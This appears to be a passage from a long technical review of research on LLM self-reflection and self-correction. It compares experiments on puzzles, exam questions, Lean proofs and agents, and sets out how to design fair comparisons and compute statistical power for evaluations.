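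Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models, on the mathematics task only. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The first drop is about as large as the variation between runs, and the second is somewhat larger. They did not compare reflection with fresh second answers for either model, but the results suggest that the lack of improvement was not limited to models from 2024.

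### Does a second look add information?

Tao and colleagues offer the general explanation that a model revising without outside information cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer. If that were a theorem, it would settle the question for intrinsic self-correction in every model.

Let X be the task, Y the right answer and A₁ the model's first answer. The model computes A₁ from X, using what it learned in training and some random choices that have nothing to do with Y. Anyone who already has the task and the model's training therefore learns nothing more about Y from seeing A₁. With the training held fixed, this means that

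H(Y | X, A₁) = H(Y | X),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Y given whatever stands after the bar. The result belongs to a family that includes the data processing inequality, a standard theorem by which no amount of processing can increase the information that data carry about something else. So far the argument is correct.

The second answer may still be better than the first. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty of an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything the task implies, which real models and people have not done.

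Suppose the task is to find the only whole number from 1 to 1,000 that is a multiple of 7, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 13. The task determines the answer completely, so H(Y | X) is zero, but someone who had to answer at once would probably still get it wrong. Suppose the first answer is 135, which satisfies the last two conditions but leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. On a second pass, the solver can discover the error by doing that division. Adding 143, which is 11 × 13, leaves the other two remainders unchanged, so the solver can try 278, 421, 564 and then 707, which is a multiple of 7 and the answer. The solver corrected the error through more computation, without any new facts, and starting from the wrong answer saved some of the work.

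Tao and colleagues' own measurements allow for this. They estimate information gain as

ΔI = log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of repeated runs that give the right answer on each pass. In the puzzle, seven numbers satisfy the last two conditions. A solver who picks one of these at random is right one time in seven, and a solver who goes on to check them is always right, a gain of log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. This gain can be positive without any outside information. It can also be negative, as it was for the film ratings, whereas mutual information in the theorem's sense never is. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is accuracy expressed in bits. It records what happened when these models revised, but the theorem doesn't explain why it had to happen. If it did, it would also rule out improvement by people who reread their own answers with no new information.

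Other researchers have worked out how computation can make information usable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reasoner with one limited to a set V of prediction methods. They define the usable information that X provides about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any method in V can achieve, without X in the first term and with it in the second. If V contains every possible method, this is the ordinary measure of information. If V is smaller, processing can increase it. For example, an encrypted message carries as much ordinary information as the original, but a reader who can't break the code can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a more familiar case: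 mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any external information.

This reply shows only that intrinsic self-correction is possible. The model must still do the useful computation, and it could equally use that computation for a longer first attempt or a fresh one. The reply also depends on the task containing enough information to determine the answer. The text of a film review narrows down the rating but doesn't determine it, so rereading can't remove all the uncertainty. Rereading also can't recover a fact the model never learned. The reply works best for puzzles whose answers are easy to check.

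*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) illustrates how a model can miss conclusions that it has the evidence to reach. In six of eight damaging mistakes in a set of games, a language model had found a useful rule but misread or miscompared evidence in its own tool output. Five sentences of advice to check did not make its next step more likely to match that of a successful player, but a computed note stating the missed fact did. Even so, a package that included such notes brought no detectable gain over whole games, with mean scores of 19.19 with it and 18.84 without.

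### Second chances and unreadable answers

The prediction that reflection works like another try also held fairly well on a more open-ended task. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write original trick questions that each had an obvious but wrong answer and one correct answer. The models then reflected on their rejected questions and replaced them. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, though again only rejected questions got another attempt. Simply asking for replacements worked about as well as having the models reflect in keywords or instructions. Reflecting in written explanations worked better overall, but the difference was not significant within six of the eight models.

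When a replacement also failed, it failed in the same way as the original 85% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues read this as "second-chance sampling rather than targeted repair". Some kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%, which makes the figure weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, the models repeated their mistakes more often than chance would predict, and a model that had understood its mistake should have repeated it less often.

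Revision sometimes produces larger gains. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside information on up to three tasks. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions. But Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56% to 84% on a test of causal reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. A second pass can therefore improve on the first, but these gains may come from having another try, since Zhang did not compare the revisions with fresh answers. Llama's starting score of 17% is also low for school mathematics, so something may have gone wrong with its first answers.

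One possibility is that the scoring program couldn't read them. A model may run out of space before stating its answer, or state it in the wrong format, and the program then counts it as wrong. If the second attempt is readable, the model appears to have corrected its reasoning. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the total change in accuracy into

Δ_total = Δ_content + Δ_recovered + Δ_lost.

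The first part, the content part, covers cases where both answers were readable. The second counts right answers that replaced unreadable ones. The third, which is zero or negative, counts right answers that were replaced by unreadable ones. Where unreadable answers were common, these formatting effects were larger than the changes in content. For two large models from 2026, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, the content part was exactly zero in all five tests, although the tests were small and the apparent gains reached 27.5 points. The smallest models that Chen and colleagues tested, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did change the content of their answers, often for the worse.

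Stronger models seem more inclined to keep their answers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models trained to reason at length wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer. The reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the text and added a small gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points in accuracy, though they occurred within a single answer rather than as a separate step. Training may also affect how much reflection helps. The model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4 points from its second answer with no outside feedback, which would be impossible if the information argument were literally true.

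### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

The direct tests of unaided revision mostly cover models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest OpenAI model among them is GPT-5.2, and the largest models from 2026 are Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra. None of the tests includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested both and four other models on a different task, which was to match three short handwritten answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a variant in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it saw the answers without context. Its readiness to diagnose stereotyping was therefore no sign of good judgement. But the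 models didn't try again after explaining their choices, so the study doesn't show whether the diagnosis would have helped.

The *DecompGym* experiments did include newer models, such as GPT-6 Luna, but their agents received a judge's reasons for each rejection, which is external feedback that the sceptical argument doesn't cover. The argument is also weaker for agents that act than for models that answer questions, because the transcript of a failed trial contains the environment's responses as well as the agent's reasoning.

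## The case that it depends on whether errors can be checked

The other two positions may each be right about different tasks. In the remainder puzzle, checking an answer was much easier than finding one, but the only way to check a film rating is to read the review and rate the film again.

On this view, reflection helps when a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one, or when outside feedback locates the error. Otherwise, reflection is just another attempt at the answer, and a risky one. Even with a good check, an agent can detect an error and still be unable to correct it.

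### Puzzles, exam questions and word games

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on five models that had no tools, answer key or other outside feedback. The clearest case was Boolean satisfiability. Each puzzle lists conditions, such as "x₇ or x₁₁ is true", and the solver must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. A sample puzzle with 19 variables and 40 conditions has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible settings, but checking one only requires reading 40 short lines.

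The other five benchmarks were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (23 kinds of difficult reasoning problem), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic knowledge) and the games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. For the logic puzzles and games, Stav and colleagues used two steps: the model answered, then saw the task again with its answer and kept or replaced it. For the reasoning problems and exam questions, they added a written critique between the first answer and the revision.

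The table compares the logic puzzles with the exam questions. Each figure is a percentage of all tasks, so the score after reflection is the first score plus repair minus damage, apart from rounding.

| Model | Puzzles: before → after | Repair | Damage | Exam: before → after | Repair | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
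| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the puzzles, every model improved and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam questions, the gains were smaller, and only those of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. Claude Haiku at first answered only 11% of the exam questions correctly, then changed its answers from right to wrong on 8.5% of all the questions. It therefore lost about three quarters of its right answers, and made up for them with new ones on other questions. That looks more like reshuffling answers than checking them, and with first scores this low, some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. By contrast, Mistral lost only about 6% of its right answers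 on the puzzles.

Results on the reasoning problems fell in between. All five models improved, by 1.4 to 11.7 points, when they had to write out an answer. On the multiple-choice problems, Mistral and Claude Haiku got slightly worse, and Claude Haiku's damage reached 13.25% of all tasks.

### Does the gain follow checkability?

Logic puzzles differ from exam questions in many ways besides being easy to check, so Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each of the 23 kinds of problem from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could check a proposed answer and how much reasoning it took to produce one. The average gain from reflection had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly).

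Both correlations fit the conditional view, if reasoning intensity is a fair proxy for how hard an answer is to produce. Film recommendation, which the judges rated near the bottom on both scales, lost 4.3 points. First-pass accuracy had almost no correlation with the gains (0.05), so they weren't simply larger where models had started out worse.

There are exceptions, though. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came from zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The judges rated these below the midpoint for ease of checking. A bracket-matching task got the highest rating for ease of checking but gained only 3.1 points. Gains correlated significantly with ease of checking in three of the five models, and with reasoning intensity in two. Because the evidence covers just 23 kinds of problem and relies on language models as judges, it supports only a tendency.

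The word games allowed many reasonable moves, so reflection served more as a second opinion. In Codenames, the model had to give a one-word clue that pointed to three target words and away from three decoys. A second model then guessed, gaining a point for each target and losing one for each decoy. Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a high revision rate is a warning sign, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29. Perhaps Claude Haiku's first clues were better than its replacements, and the task gave it no feedback that would have shown this.

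### What the single-pass baseline leaves open

Stav and colleagues compared reflection with the model's first answer and never with a second attempt. The sceptical explanation therefore remains available even for the logic puzzles. If a model solves a share p of the puzzles at its first attempt, and a second attempt had the same independent chance of success, then at least one of the two would be right in

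1 − (1 − p)²

of cases. That comes to 57% for Mistral, 94% for Claude Haiku, 95% for DeepSeek and 85% for Flash Lite. Reflection reached 65%, 94%, 93% and 83%. Real retries would do somewhat worse than the formula, because puzzles that defeat a model once tend to defeat it again. Even so, only Mistral clearly did better than two fresh attempts might have done.

The model's check still has value despite the comparison, because something has to pick the right answer out of the two. A short program could do that for logic puzzles, but the models did it unaided. They may not have used the failed answer to find a better one, though.

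The prompts also differed. The review prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one, while the first prompt only asked it to analyse the formula and satisfy every condition. Stav and colleagues made sure the review added no new facts about the task, but a checking procedure can help even without them. When Huang, Chen and colleagues moved a missing requirement into the first prompt of a Self-Refine task, the benefit of revision disappeared. The same could happen here if the first prompt told the model to verify its answer before submitting it.

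### Finding the mistake and fixing it

The view that the benefit of reflection depends on whether errors can be checked predates these experiments. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities that reflection combines, finding a mistake and correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to problems such as sorting words alphabetically, marked the first mistake, if any, in each, and asked five models to find it. GPT-4 did best, naming the right step or correctly reporting no mistake in 52.9% of cases. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on most of the same tasks.

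Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once its location was known. The harness cut the solution off just before the first mistake, had the model rewrite that step until it changed, and let it continue to a new answer. Depending on the task, this repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with between 5% and 22% when the harness picked the step at random. Using the known location also turned fewer right answers wrong on four of the five tasks and made no difference on the fifth. Even so, a model that was already right 99% of the time would have lost accuracy on one of the tasks.

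Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the bottleneck. However, their method gave the model no written diagnosis and did not even tell it that it had made a mistake. A sceptic could fairly describe the method as a retry from a good starting point. An oracle also supplied the location of the mistake. A small model that they trained to find mistakes did better than PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but still not well enough for the method to work reliably.

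More recent results suggest that the main obstacle to correcting errors varies. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, the weaker models did worse than guessing even when an oracle identified which answers were wrong. More specific feedback may help. The *DecompGym* agents succeeded on the next attempt after 41 of 44 rejections with a specific defect listed, but after only 25 of 64 with a general comment that the solution wasn't good enough. This gap may also reflect a difference in how hard the two groups of failures were to fix.

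### Hard questions and easy ones

Another early version of the position held that the benefit of reflection depends on how difficult the question is. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer using all the answers and critiques. In a control version, they gave the model four answers but no critiques, so the comparison shows what the critiques added.

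The critiques raised a score for similarity to the reference answers from 60.7 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 76.2%. Li and colleagues sorted the HotpotQA questions by human ratings of difficulty and by how many of the model's candidate answers were right. In a larger version, they used ten candidates and slightly altered some of the questions to provoke more wrong answers. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

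So reflection helped when the model was mostly wrong, and it kept helping for longer when the question was hard. But the model may not have been checking anything. It usually chose the most common candidate when it had no critiques, and did so less often when it had them. Departing from the majority helps when the majority is wrong and hurts when it is right, whatever the critiques contain.

The finding is also hard to use, because an agent that knew how many of its answers were right would hardly need to reflect. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate the proportion of correct answers, but the results were unsatisfactory. They suggest using disagreement among the candidate answers instead, so that the agent reflects only when its answers vary.

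### Checking with outside tools

A tool may be able to check an answer when the model can't. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models check their draft answers to factual questions by searching the web and to mathematical ones by running a program. In a control version, the model had no search engine and made up the evidence itself.

Most of CRITIC's gains depended on the search engine. With it, ChatGPT's share of exactly matching answers on three sets of factual questions rose from 51.8% to 62.0%, from 72.9% to 75.1% and from 32.7% to 40.3%. Without it, the shares rose only to 55.2%, 73.5% and 33.1%. But a search can supply missing facts as well as expose errors. On the third set, an agent that searched while writing its first answer scored 39.1%, almost as much as CRITIC, although it did much worse than CRITIC on the other two.

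The program interpreter mattered less. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's feedback and to 77.0% without it. An interpreter shows whether a program runs and what number it prints, but a program that divides where it should multiply still runs. The usefulness of an outside check depends on whether it can detect the kind of mistake the model makes.

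Formal mathematics should be the ideal case, because the compiler for the proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid and otherwise reports an error. CRITIC's successors have had some success here. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found that extra independent attempts barely helped a general-purpose model that rarely succeeded on its first try, while feedback about the errors improved its results. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) solved one problem from the Putnam mathematics competition in five rounds of checking and revision after ten independent rounds had failed, though one problem is weak evidence.

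A more controlled experiment gave a less favourable result. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, took 167 difficult problems, each with a failed proof, and gave the model Qwen3.6-27B four new attempts at each under several conditions. When the prompt included the failed proof, the model solved 18. Adding the compiler's error message raised this to 40, while adding an error message from a different problem raised it only to 26 or 27, so the content of the feedback mattered. But the model solved 45 when it was given neither the failed proof nor an error message, only an instruction to produce a correct proof.

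The harm came from the failed proof, which Qwen often copied outright. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of a different theorem, the copying almost stopped and the number of problems solved rose to 42. The error messages helped mainly with proofs written in an outdated version of Lean's syntax. They did not help a smaller specialist model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which solved 12 of 137 problems with its failed proof and the message, 14 with the proof alone and 34 with just the instruction. Many of its error messages were about names that had changed since its training, so the model may have been able to identify the wrong name but not supply the new one.

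These models saw raw failures and did not write lessons from them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* combined feedback with a memory and, in its best version, search tools, which might explain its better results. A well-written lesson could keep the useful error message and leave out the proof that a model might copy.

A check can also fail because the agent doesn't use it or the tool is wrong. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave mathematical agents plausible but false tool results. Accuracy returned to 100% when reflection was required but only to 80% when checking was optional, because the models often skipped it. Even good feedback may not make a model a good judge of its own work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gave a business agent a program that recomputed its results, and found signs that a model evaluating its own output still did worse than an independent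 one.

### Predictions that separate the three positions

All three positions can explain why a score rises after reflection. They differ on how a reflective agent should compare with one that simply tries again, particularly if both can use the same check to decide when to stop. If reflection teaches the agent something, the reflective agent should win on most tasks where a failed trial contains useful information, even if no one can readily verify the answer. If reflection only gives the agent another try, the two should tie on every task. The conditional position predicts that the reflective agent's advantage grows as checking an answer becomes easier relative to producing one, and disappears where checking is no easier. Testing this would require rating tasks for checkability in advance and then running both agents on all of them. Stav and colleagues did this, but only with the reflective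 agent.

Another test replaces the feedback with feedback from a different task. If the sceptical view is right, this should make no difference, but if either of the other two positions is right, performance should fall. It fell for Qwen but not for DeepSeek-Prover. Yet repairing failed attempts gave Qwen no advantage over fresh attempts, even though no field has more reliable checking. Feedback that shows the fault can therefore help a model repair a failed attempt, but starting over may still be the better choice.

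If the benefit of self-reflection depends on whether errors can be checked, a model that can check its own answers should leave the right ones alone, even without an oracle to stop it from changing them. The five models did this on the logic puzzles. A model that can't check its answers should fix more wrong ones as it revises more often, but also spoil more right ones, with little net gain. A prompt that only encourages more revision should therefore improve accuracy on logic puzzles but leave it unchanged or lower it on film ratings.

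## What a fair comparison must hold equal

How useful reflection looks depends heavily on what the reflective agent is compared with. Suppose a researcher gives the shopping agent 200 orders. With reflection on, the agent writes a lesson after a failed trial and tries again. With reflection off, it gets one trial per order. The reflective version will almost certainly fill more orders, but it also got a second trial, a signal that the first had failed, an extra model call and a longer prompt. A fair experiment needs to control for each of these.

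### The best possible first attempt

The versions of the agent with and without reflection should use the same model, tools and starting state, including the shop's stock and prices. The prompts also need equal care, which is harder to check. If the reflection prompt reminds the agent to confirm the material, size and price, but the first prompt only says to buy what the shopper wants, any improvement may come from the reminder rather than from reflection. The researcher should put that reminder in the first prompt of both versions.

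Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and found studies that gave the model more help with revising an answer than with writing the first one. Some first prompts in Self-Refine included worked examples with the wrong labels for the task, while the revision prompts had suitable examples. In experiments on removing toxic language, the first prompt often didn't ask for harmless text, so the model could improve just by following an instruction it hadn't been given before. RARR let the model search the web when revising an answer but not when first writing it.

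A fair comparison starts from the best-possible initial response, a term Kamoi and colleagues use for a first answer that draws on everything the correction step can use. They make an exception for code interpreters, since a model can't easily use one to improve a program it hasn't written yet. A good first attempt can also take far fewer model calls. In the Self-Refine task that Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated, one call with a clear prompt did better than seven calls of drafting and revising with an unclear prompt.

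A carelessly designed test can also make reflection look less effective than it is. The 2023 prompt instructing GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answers was hardly a fair test. Kamoi and colleagues say that researchers who report negative results must use strong correction prompts, and recommend that they also test with the outside tools real users would have.

Kamoi and colleagues also separate three questions that researchers often confuse: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. Comparing the final answer with the first is enough to answer the first two questions, but the third requires a comparison with strong alternative methods that use a similar amount of computation. Stav and colleagues, for example, answered the first question for logic puzzles but not the third. Kamoi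 and colleagues found no major study that had shown unaided self-correction under fair conditions, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check.

### Keeping the answer key out

A reflective agent needs a rule for when to reflect and when to stop. RCI, a 2023 method, used the answer key to decide. Kamoi and colleagues classify such designs as unrealistic and argue that they can't be used to answer any of the three questions.

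The same problem can be harder to notice with agents. Many simulated environments report at the end of a trial whether the agent succeeded, and the harness may use that report to stop at the first success. Giving the report to the agent both with and without reflection removes an obvious advantage, but both scores will still be higher than in real use. Stopping at the first success also hides any damage that further reflection would do. To measure that damage, the researcher has to let the agent decide when to reflect, using only signals it would have in practice, such as an error message at the checkout. The score should be based on the result the agent finally submits.

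### Another try and its cost

One version of the agent may be luckier in its first trial. To remove this difference, both versions should continue from the same first trial, as in the VRL-Bench and *DecompGym* experiments. If that trial fails, one version retries with a lesson and the other without one.

An experiment that doesn't compare reflection with simply retrying can greatly overstate the value of reflection. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single attempt, but given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once. The attempts were independent, so the agent carried no lessons from one to the next. A researcher who compared five reflective trials with a single ordinary one could therefore credit reflection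 with 18.5 percentage points that came from trying again.

Agents given the same number of trials don't necessarily use the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If a trial uses 20,000 tokens and each reflection uses 5,000, then five trials with four reflections between them use 120,000 tokens, as many as six trials without reflection. The true difference may be larger, because the model rereads the lessons from its reflections at every step of the later trials. The count should include failed calls and any reasoning that the user doesn't see.

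Whether to compare agents with equal trials or equal tokens depends on the purpose. If each failed trial sends a shopper the wrong boots, the number of trials matters more, and the agent may as well think longer between them. If the trials take place in a simulation, the amount of computation probably matters more. A good experiment includes both comparisons, because an agent that reflects could do better than one that doesn't when they have equal trials, but worse when they have equal tokens.

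Besides retrying, an agent could use the extra budget to generate several answers and choose among them. Kamoi and colleagues recommend comparing self-correction with two such methods, majority voting and picking the best answer. The shopping agent could run several independent trials up to the checkout and then buy the product that most of them chose. Voting works best when right answers agree, as in arithmetic, and less well when several products would satisfy the shopper. An agent writing a program could instead test several independent attempts and submit one that passes. This is a demanding standard, but someone deciding whether to pay for reflection would want to know whether another method gives better results for the same money.

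### The lesson or just more text?

Even if the reflective agent also beats the plain retry, the extra information it received could explain the difference. The comparison should therefore include a third agent that gets the raw feedback, such as the shop's message or the transcript of the failed trial, without a written diagnosis. If this agent does as well as the reflective one, the feedback was useful but the reflection added nothing.

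Retrying with the raw transcript can't replace the plain retry as a baseline. In the Lean experiments by Li and Li, a model did worse when shown its failed proof than when it started afresh, partly because it copied the proof. A reflective agent could therefore beat an agent that sees the transcript just because its short lesson leaves out the harmful material. If plain retries fill 60% of the orders, retries with the transcript 50% and retries with a lesson 58%, the lesson is better than the transcript but worse than a plain retry.

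The lesson might also help for reasons unrelated to its content. Just reading that the last attempt failed could push the agent toward a different product. Researchers can test this with a sham condition, which works somewhat like a placebo in medicine. The agent gets a lesson of the same length, but based on the wrong evidence, such as the transcript of someone else's order.

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) included a sham of this kind. In the REFLEX system, a language model repeatedly improves a short control program. The model first acts as a critic, writing a diagnosis based on a picture of how the program behaved. The same model then rewrites the program using the diagnosis, without seeing the picture. One task was Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up a simulated double pendulum.

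In the sham version, the critic saw a picture from a different program. Another version gave it a blank picture, and a third had no critic and used the saved calls for more rewrites. Each version ran ten times with matching random seeds, and every model call counted toward the total. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| What the critic saw | Average calls to reach the target | Final score |
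|---|---|---|
| The right picture | 5.5 | −0.135 |
| A blank picture | 9.5 | −0.139 |
| A picture from another program | 14.7 | −0.143 |
| (No critic) | 10.3 | −0.137 |

A critic with a blank picture was about as useful as no critic, so the extra call and text did little by themselves, and the benefit came mainly from the right picture. Compared with no critic, the right picture reduced the number of calls by 4.8. The gap between the right and wrong pictures was 9.2 calls, but this overstates the benefit of a good diagnosis because the other 4.4 calls apparently came from being misled by the wrong picture. Since a sham lesson can do harm, the experiment also needs a version with no lesson.

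Ten runs are too few to be sure about that harm. The averages of 14.7 and 10.3 calls have standard errors of 4.4 and 3.3, where a standard error is the typical amount an average would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. Every version reached the target in all ten runs, and the advantage in final score over the version without a critic was not significant, so the diagnosis seems to have helped the system reach the target sooner but not produce a better program. The number of calls also varies a lot between Wang's experiments. In the main comparison on the same task, the full system needed a median of 12 or 13 calls. In a test with a limit of 20 calls, it reached the target in only six of ten runs, no more than the version without a critic, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.5 calls. The experiment is a good model of how to test a reflection step, but its estimate of the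 benefit is unreliable.

### Switching reflection off

For the models of 2023, deleting the reflection step from the harness removed reflection well enough. But newer models that reason at length often check their own work unprompted, so the same experiment measures only what a separate step adds to the reflection already in the baseline.

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a way to reduce this internal reflection. They split each model's reasoning into steps at the blank lines and labelled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". In one small model, these steps made up 23% of the reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 36% on MATH-500, a harder set.

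They then looked inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Yan and colleagues averaged the activations at the start of the reflective steps and subtracted the average at the start of the other steps. The result, d, is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with reflection. When the model answered new questions, they changed the activations z at the start of each step to

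z′ = z + λd.

A negative λ makes the model reflect less often, and a positive λ makes it reflect more.

The models were less accurate when they reflected more, but hard questions also prompt more reflection, so simply comparing answers with more and less reflection would have been misleading. Changing λ lets a researcher vary the amount of reflection while keeping the question the same.

With the strongest suppression of reflection in the main tests, QwQ-32B wrote 32% less on GSM8K and 21% less on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters lost 1.8 and 3.8 points of accuracy on the same sets, and 7.7 points on questions about high-school computer science. Much of the reflection therefore seems redundant in the stronger model but not in the weaker one. The smaller model's loss on MATH-500 was greatest on questions of medium difficulty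 (6.8 points) and negligible on the hardest, which it nearly always got wrong anyway.

Suppression made reflection rarer but did not eliminate it. It also shortened the rest of the reasoning, though by much less, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from that shortening. The method requires access to a model's activations, so researchers can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface.

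Kang and colleagues tried a blunter method with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, ending its reasoning as soon as it produced a first answer. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the text became 30% shorter. In their wider study, nearly all reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Those rare corrections can still raise accuracy by a few points, because one solution may contain several reflections. But the study counted only reflections after the first answer, so it missed any checking the model did before that. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which suggests that they are poor at detecting when reflection is worthwhile.

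For most experiments on agents, the practical choice is to give both versions the same reasoning settings and describe the result as the effect of adding a separate reflection step to a model that may already reflect. If the step adds nothing, checking may still be useful, because the model may have already done it.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the researcher follows all this advice and compares reflection with plain retries on 200 orders. Both versions fill the same 90 orders, and neither fills 62. Only the reflection version fills another 30, and only the plain-retry version fills the remaining 18. The success rate is 60% with reflection and 54% with plain retries, a difference of 6 percentage points.

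Chance alone might produce a lead of that size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each task. Here the difference is +1 when only reflection succeeds, −1 when only the retry succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is

(30 − 18) / 200 = 0.06.

The variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average:

48/200 − 0.06² = 0.2364.

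The standard error is then √(0.2364 / 200), or about 0.034, and the 95% interval is

0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.034,

which runs from about −0.7 to +12.7 points. The data are compatible with no effect and also with a large one. Another way to see this is to look only at the 48 orders on which the versions differed. If each version were equally likely to win such an order, a split of 30 to 18 or something more lopsided would occur about 11% of the time.

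Pairing the tasks has already narrowed the interval. Some orders are easy for both versions and some are hard for both, and taking the difference on each order removes that shared variation. If the researcher had treated the two sets of results as independent, the interval would have run from −3.7 to +15.7.

The researcher can also calculate how many tasks the experiment needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points, the number is

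n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2364 / 0.06² ≈ 515.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gain. With only 200 tasks, that chance falls to about 41%. Halving the gain to 3 points roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Many well-known experiments on reflection are smaller than this. The original Reflexion tests used 134 household tasks, 100 questions and 50 Rust problems. If the results varied as much as in the invented example, a test with 100 tasks would reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more. A small study is therefore weak evidence about whether reflection helps, whether it finds no benefit or a gain of 5 points.

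### Repeated runs and related tasks

The same agent can handle an order correctly in one run and fail in the next. In the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation can change an early word, and the agent then takes different steps. If the invented researcher's 6-point difference had come from a single run of each version, much of it could be due to chance.

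Repeating the experiment helps because luck averages out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared large numbers of models in pairs and found that the variation between runs was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Miller's formula for the number of tasks separates the two:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the gain to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference across tasks, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs of each version, and K is the number of runs per task. Increasing K reduces the effect of σ_A² and σ_B² but not of ω².

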